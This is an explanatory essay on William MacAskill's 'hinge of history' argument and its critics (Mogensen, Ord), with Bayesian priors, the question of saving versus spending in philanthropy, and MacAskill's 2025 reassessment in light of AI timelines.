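Evidence can sometimes overcome a tiny prior probability. Any particular order of a shuffled pack has a chance of about one in 10^68, yet we believe what we see when we deal the cards. MacAskill compares the hinge claim to a pack that comes out in perfect order, from two to ace in every suit, which would make anyone suspect that nobody had shuffled it. He thinks people who conclude that they live at the most important moment ever should similarly suspect their own reasoning. Current events easily seem more important than others, and people who want the world to take extinction seriously have a motive to exaggerate. The Chinese philosopher Li Si made a similar claim in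 the third century BC, when he urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

MacAskill measures how strong the evidence would have to be with the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A clinical trial that barely reaches the usual threshold for significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and a factor of 100 counts as decisive. Raising a claim's probability from one in 100 million to one in 10 takes a factor of about 10 million. The evidence for a time of perils or a coming lock-in consists of informal arguments, and MacAskill can't see why they should be millions of times stronger evidence than a good trial.

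William MacAskill's 2019 forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* estimates how much apparent signs that we are might count as evidence. If this were the most influential time, we would certainly see such signs. If it weren't, there might still be a 1 percent chance of seeing equally good ones, since people probably had them in at least one of the last hundred centuries, for example during the rise of Christianity or the world wars. That gives a Bayes factor of 100, meaning that the signs multiply the odds that this is the most influential time by 100. After weighing the other evidence too, he put the probability that ours is the most influential century at 0.1 to 1 percent, a range he called "very made-up and very unstable".

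### The inductive argument

MacAskill also argues that influentialness has been rising and will probably continue to rise. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that werewolves lived in Belgium. He didn't know about asteroid impacts and couldn't have prevented them. He probably also thought that slavery was natural and that torturing heretics was right. We would surely prefer that he had left his money to us rather than spend it himself.

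The case is weaker for 1970, when people knew about nuclear weapons and computer scientists already worried about intelligent machines. But scientists developed the idea of a nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. Many questions remain open, including how to value tiny probabilities of enormous gains and how well civilisation would recover from a collapse. People in 2200 will probably have better answers, so MacAskill expects them to spend money better than we can. He doesn't think we should wait forever, because knowledge will eventually grow more slowly and each generation of delay leaves less of the future to influence.

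Part of the argument depends on later people having better values, not just different ones. MacAskill grants in a 2019 post that a Victorian who regarded values as a matter of attitude might have preferred to act on his own values immediately rather than leave money to people who rejected them.

Opportunities can also disappear while knowledge grows. A donor in the 1960s could have helped to eradicate smallpox, which a donor today can't do despite understanding far more about disease. MacAskill replies that nobody could have reliably picked out such successes in advance, given how often aid projects failed. Even if he is right, the example shows that the best available opportunities don't always improve over time.

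### Unsustainable growth

MacAskill considers the speed of economic and technological progress the strongest evidence that our time is unusual, stronger than the fact that we all live on one planet. The world economy grows by about 3.5 percent a year. Even at 2 percent a year, after 10,000 years there would be 10^19 times today's entire output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow down, and nearly all of a long future will be less eventful than the present. If humanity's fate depends on a few inventions, such as advanced AI or some new weapon, people are more likely to develop them while technology is advancing quickly.

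MacAskill says that if someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, they should be at least 10 percent confident that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. If every 10,000-year period in a billion years were equally likely to be the most influential, ours would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance. But spread evenly over a hundred centuries, the 10 percent gives our century only 0.1 percent. If fast growth lasts only five centuries, ours gets 2 percent.

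MacAskill concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but that we have little reason to think we are among them. He adds that fast growth makes long-term projects harder, because nobody can plan for unforeseen inventions.

### What if nobody comes after us?

On MacAskill's version of the hinge claim, we are among the most influential of a trillion trillion people. This can be true only if those people come to exist, so his version assumes that humanity survives. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that Parfit thought our time was decisive because survival was in doubt. If we knew that MacAskill's version was true, we would know that humanity was going to last, and preventing extinction this century would not be urgent.

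Mogensen suggests requiring only that the *expected* number of future people be astronomical, which changes the prior a great deal. Let *N* be the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions. If we knew *N*, the chance of being among the million most influential would be 1/*N*. Since we don't, we have to average 1/*N* over all the possibilities, which gives E(1/*N*). This can be far larger than 1/E(*N*), which is 1 divided by the average value of *N*.

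Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the 7.7 billion people in Mogensen's example are the last, and a 90 percent chance that a trillion trillion others follow. In the bad case *N* is 7,700, so

E(1/*N*) ≥ 0.1 × 1/7,700 = 1/77,000,

while 1/E(*N*) is about 10^-18. The correct figure is at least thirteen orders of magnitude higher.

One in 77,000 is still small, but mostly because a million people are a tiny fraction of those alive. We could ask about whole generations instead. If there is a 10 percent chance that ours is the last, the prior probability that it is the most influential generation from now on is at least 10 percent, since there may be no later ones.

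In a March 2020 correction to his post, MacAskill said that the claim to focus on is that ours is both the most influential century and one with an enormous future ahead of it. Mogensen's calculation does little to raise the probability of this combined claim, because nearly all of his one in 77,000 probability comes from the case where nobody lives after us. The base-rate argument therefore still counts against people who are confident both that humanity will survive and that our generation will have mattered most. But a donor deciding whether to save can't ignore the possibility that humanity ends with us, because then nobody would spend what she leaves.

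Mogensen also doubts the inductive argument. If influence has risen throughout history, we are more influential than any of the 100 billion or more people before us, and by self-sampling that should be very unlikely too. Calling our ancestors less influential than us is also odd, since they could affect us and we can't affect them. MacAskill's definition allows this because much of what they did for later people counts as investment.

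But the line between spending and investing is unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as an investment, yet he says that people in 1600 had few good opportunities for direct spending, with the possible exception of shaping the values of the time, perhaps through religious institutions. Mogensen considers defining an investment as anything we do for the sake of the distant future rather than for an early payoff. By that definition, nearly everything a longtermist does is investing, including preventing extinction.

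The trend in the effectiveness of direct spending also leaves out how much good investing would have done. Suppose that a unit of resources spent directly did 1 unit of good in 1600, 10 in 1900 and 100 today, and that investing it would have done exactly as much good each time. Direct spending would have become a hundred times as effective, but the two options would have been equally good at every date. A donor choosing between them needs to know the difference in how much good they do, and MacAskill gives no history of that difference.

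### Ord's alternative prior

In a comment on the 2019 post, Ord agreed that our evidence probably couldn't overcome a prior as low as MacAskill's, but he rejected that prior, which treats every period as equally likely to be the most influential. Ord thinks early periods should get more weight because some turning points can happen only once. If humanity dies out or locks in its values this century, for example, later centuries can't decide its fate.

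For cases like this, he often uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose an event has the same chance of happening in every period, and we start with no idea what that chance is. If it has not happened in *n* periods, its chance of happening in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives a one in 2,002 chance of a decisive event this century. Ord prefers a variant that gives one in 4,002.

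He would also measure time in lives rather than years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, so the coming century adds about a twentieth to human history. This makes the prior about 5 percent, or 2.5 percent with his preferred variant. He thinks the available evidence could easily raise it above 10 percent.

MacAskill replied that Laplace's rule gives absurd results for similar claims. The first person ever to live would have to be 50 percent confident of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. The answer also depends on when we start counting. If we start with farming, about 100 centuries ago, the chance is roughly one in 100. If we start with the genus *Homo*, it is one in 20,000. And the probabilities don't add up. If only three people will ever live, the chances that each is the most influential come to

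1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4,

although one of them must be.

Ord answered that he would use the rule when the number of future people is very uncertain, or when an event at one time rules out the same event later, but not for strength when the total population is known. His main point was only that the prior should fall over time. He also objected that MacAskill's prior would make extinction or lock-in in the next century almost impossible before anyone had looked at nuclear weapons or pathogens.

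Ord and MacAskill are partly addressing different questions. Ord's rule gives the chance that something decisive happens, whereas MacAskill asks whether we can do more about it than anyone else could. A decisive event that nobody could have influenced would not make its century influential. Even so, Ord's criticism seriously weakens the base-rate argument. Someone who gives Ord's approach only a 10 percent chance of being right, and otherwise accepts MacAskill's, still gets a prior of 0.25 to 0.5 percent. From 0.5 percent, a Bayes factor of about 22 is enough to reach 10 percent. MacAskill accepts that earlier people deserve extra weight, but he wants to add that weight as evidence rather than build it into the prior. In his later chapter, he calls Ord's proposal a red herring.

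### What waiting can cost

A donor who saves money for 200 years is betting that people will still exist to use it. If humanity goes extinct before then, the fund becomes worthless and nobody can correct the mistake of waiting.

By itself, this risk does little to reduce the value of waiting. At a risk of 20 percent per century, humanity has a 64 percent chance of lasting 200 years, so savings that grow 17,000-fold in that time have an expected value of about 11,000 times the original sum. The forum post *Giving now vs later for existential risk* (2020) reaches a similar result with a simple model. It assumes that a donor spends everything either now or in a century, that each halving of the risk costs the same amount, and that the reduction is permanent. Under these assumptions, spending now is better only if the yearly probability of extinction is higher than the interest rate. The post's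 average of published estimates is 0.23 percent a year, and the highest is 0.71 percent, which is less than investors can usually earn.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. In the earlier example, where the risk is 20 percent in each of the first two centuries and then passes, removing a percentage point of risk does a quarter more good in the second century than now. But there is only an 80 percent chance that anyone will be there to do it, so the two are worth the same today. The donor should therefore act in whichever of these centuries she can remove more risk, and if she waits until the second, she'll have about 130 times as much money. By the third century, humanity will be either extinct or so safe that only a tenth of a percentage point of risk is left to remove, so money saved until then will be almost useless for this purpose.

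The time of perils hypothesis can favour saving for part of the dangerous period, but it also makes saving for too long a serious mistake, and nobody knows when the period will end. If the decisive event is only ten years away, savings earning 5 percent a year will grow by only 63 percent before then, so today's opportunities don't have to be much better than later ones for spending now to do more good.

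Later spending by others can also strengthen the case for acting now, because early spending makes it more likely that humanity survives to benefit from it. In one version of the forum post's model, a donor has $1 billion, halving the risk costs $10 million, and the rest of the world will spend $100 billion to reduce the risk a century from now. That later spending raises the interest rate above which waiting is better from 0.2 to 3.2 percent. If halving the risk costs $100 billion, the rate rises only to 0.35 percent.

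Savings can also be lost while humanity survives. The forum post *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* lists expropriation and *value drift*, in which the goals of the people in charge of a fund change, as ways this can happen. If a fund had a 2 percent chance of being lost each year, its expected value would still grow about 300-fold over two centuries, but there would be a 98 percent chance that nothing was left.

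Much of the work on existential risk is hard to classify as either spending or saving. A donor who pays to train biosecurity experts today spends the money now, but most of the benefit comes later. An essay for the Global Priorities Project argues that some work is worth more when done early, such as choosing a direction for research and increasing the number of researchers. Other work is better left until the danger is closer and clearer.

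### MacAskill's change of mind

In 2025, MacAskill told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had partly changed his view. Since writing about the hinge of history, he had informally compared the predictions of people who reason from broad historical trends (the *outside view*) with those of people who reason from how a particular process works (the *inside view*). He thought the inside view had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI. He now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, though he acknowledged that leading forecasters did not share many of his views.

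He also said that the next five to ten years are special because AI is going from a tiny fraction of the economy to quite a large one, which can happen only once. This is the argument from fast growth applied to a much shorter period, so it avoids his old objection that any of the next few centuries would fit equally well. But a good run of predictions is informal evidence too, and he had once argued that such evidence could not overcome a prior of one in 100 million. If it has changed his mind, he can no longer rely on that prior as he did.

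On the new view, we also can't leave as much to wiser successors. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in about a decade, and that people can't always leave the resulting problems to future AI systems. They recommend preparing now.

MacAskill still sees some case for waiting, but now for years instead of centuries. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note he wrote with Mia Taylor, considers what donors and researchers should do if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Fewer people are preparing for the earliest date, and AI is probably more likely to take over if automation comes that soon. But a later date would leave more time to learn and to gather resources. The effective altruism community, which funds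 much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, a rate that would make it two to six times as large in eight years.

MacAskill and Taylor also estimate that a future without an AI takeover would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable if the automation came by 2035 rather than 2027. At the upper figure, lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as lowering it by 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. They think experienced researchers who can start at once may well be able to lower the risk by more than 1.5 times as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one. But they think donors can probably do more if AI takes closer to ten years, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. They describe the note as rough, and it does not cover how likely each date is, which a donor would also have to judge before deciding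 how long to keep her money.
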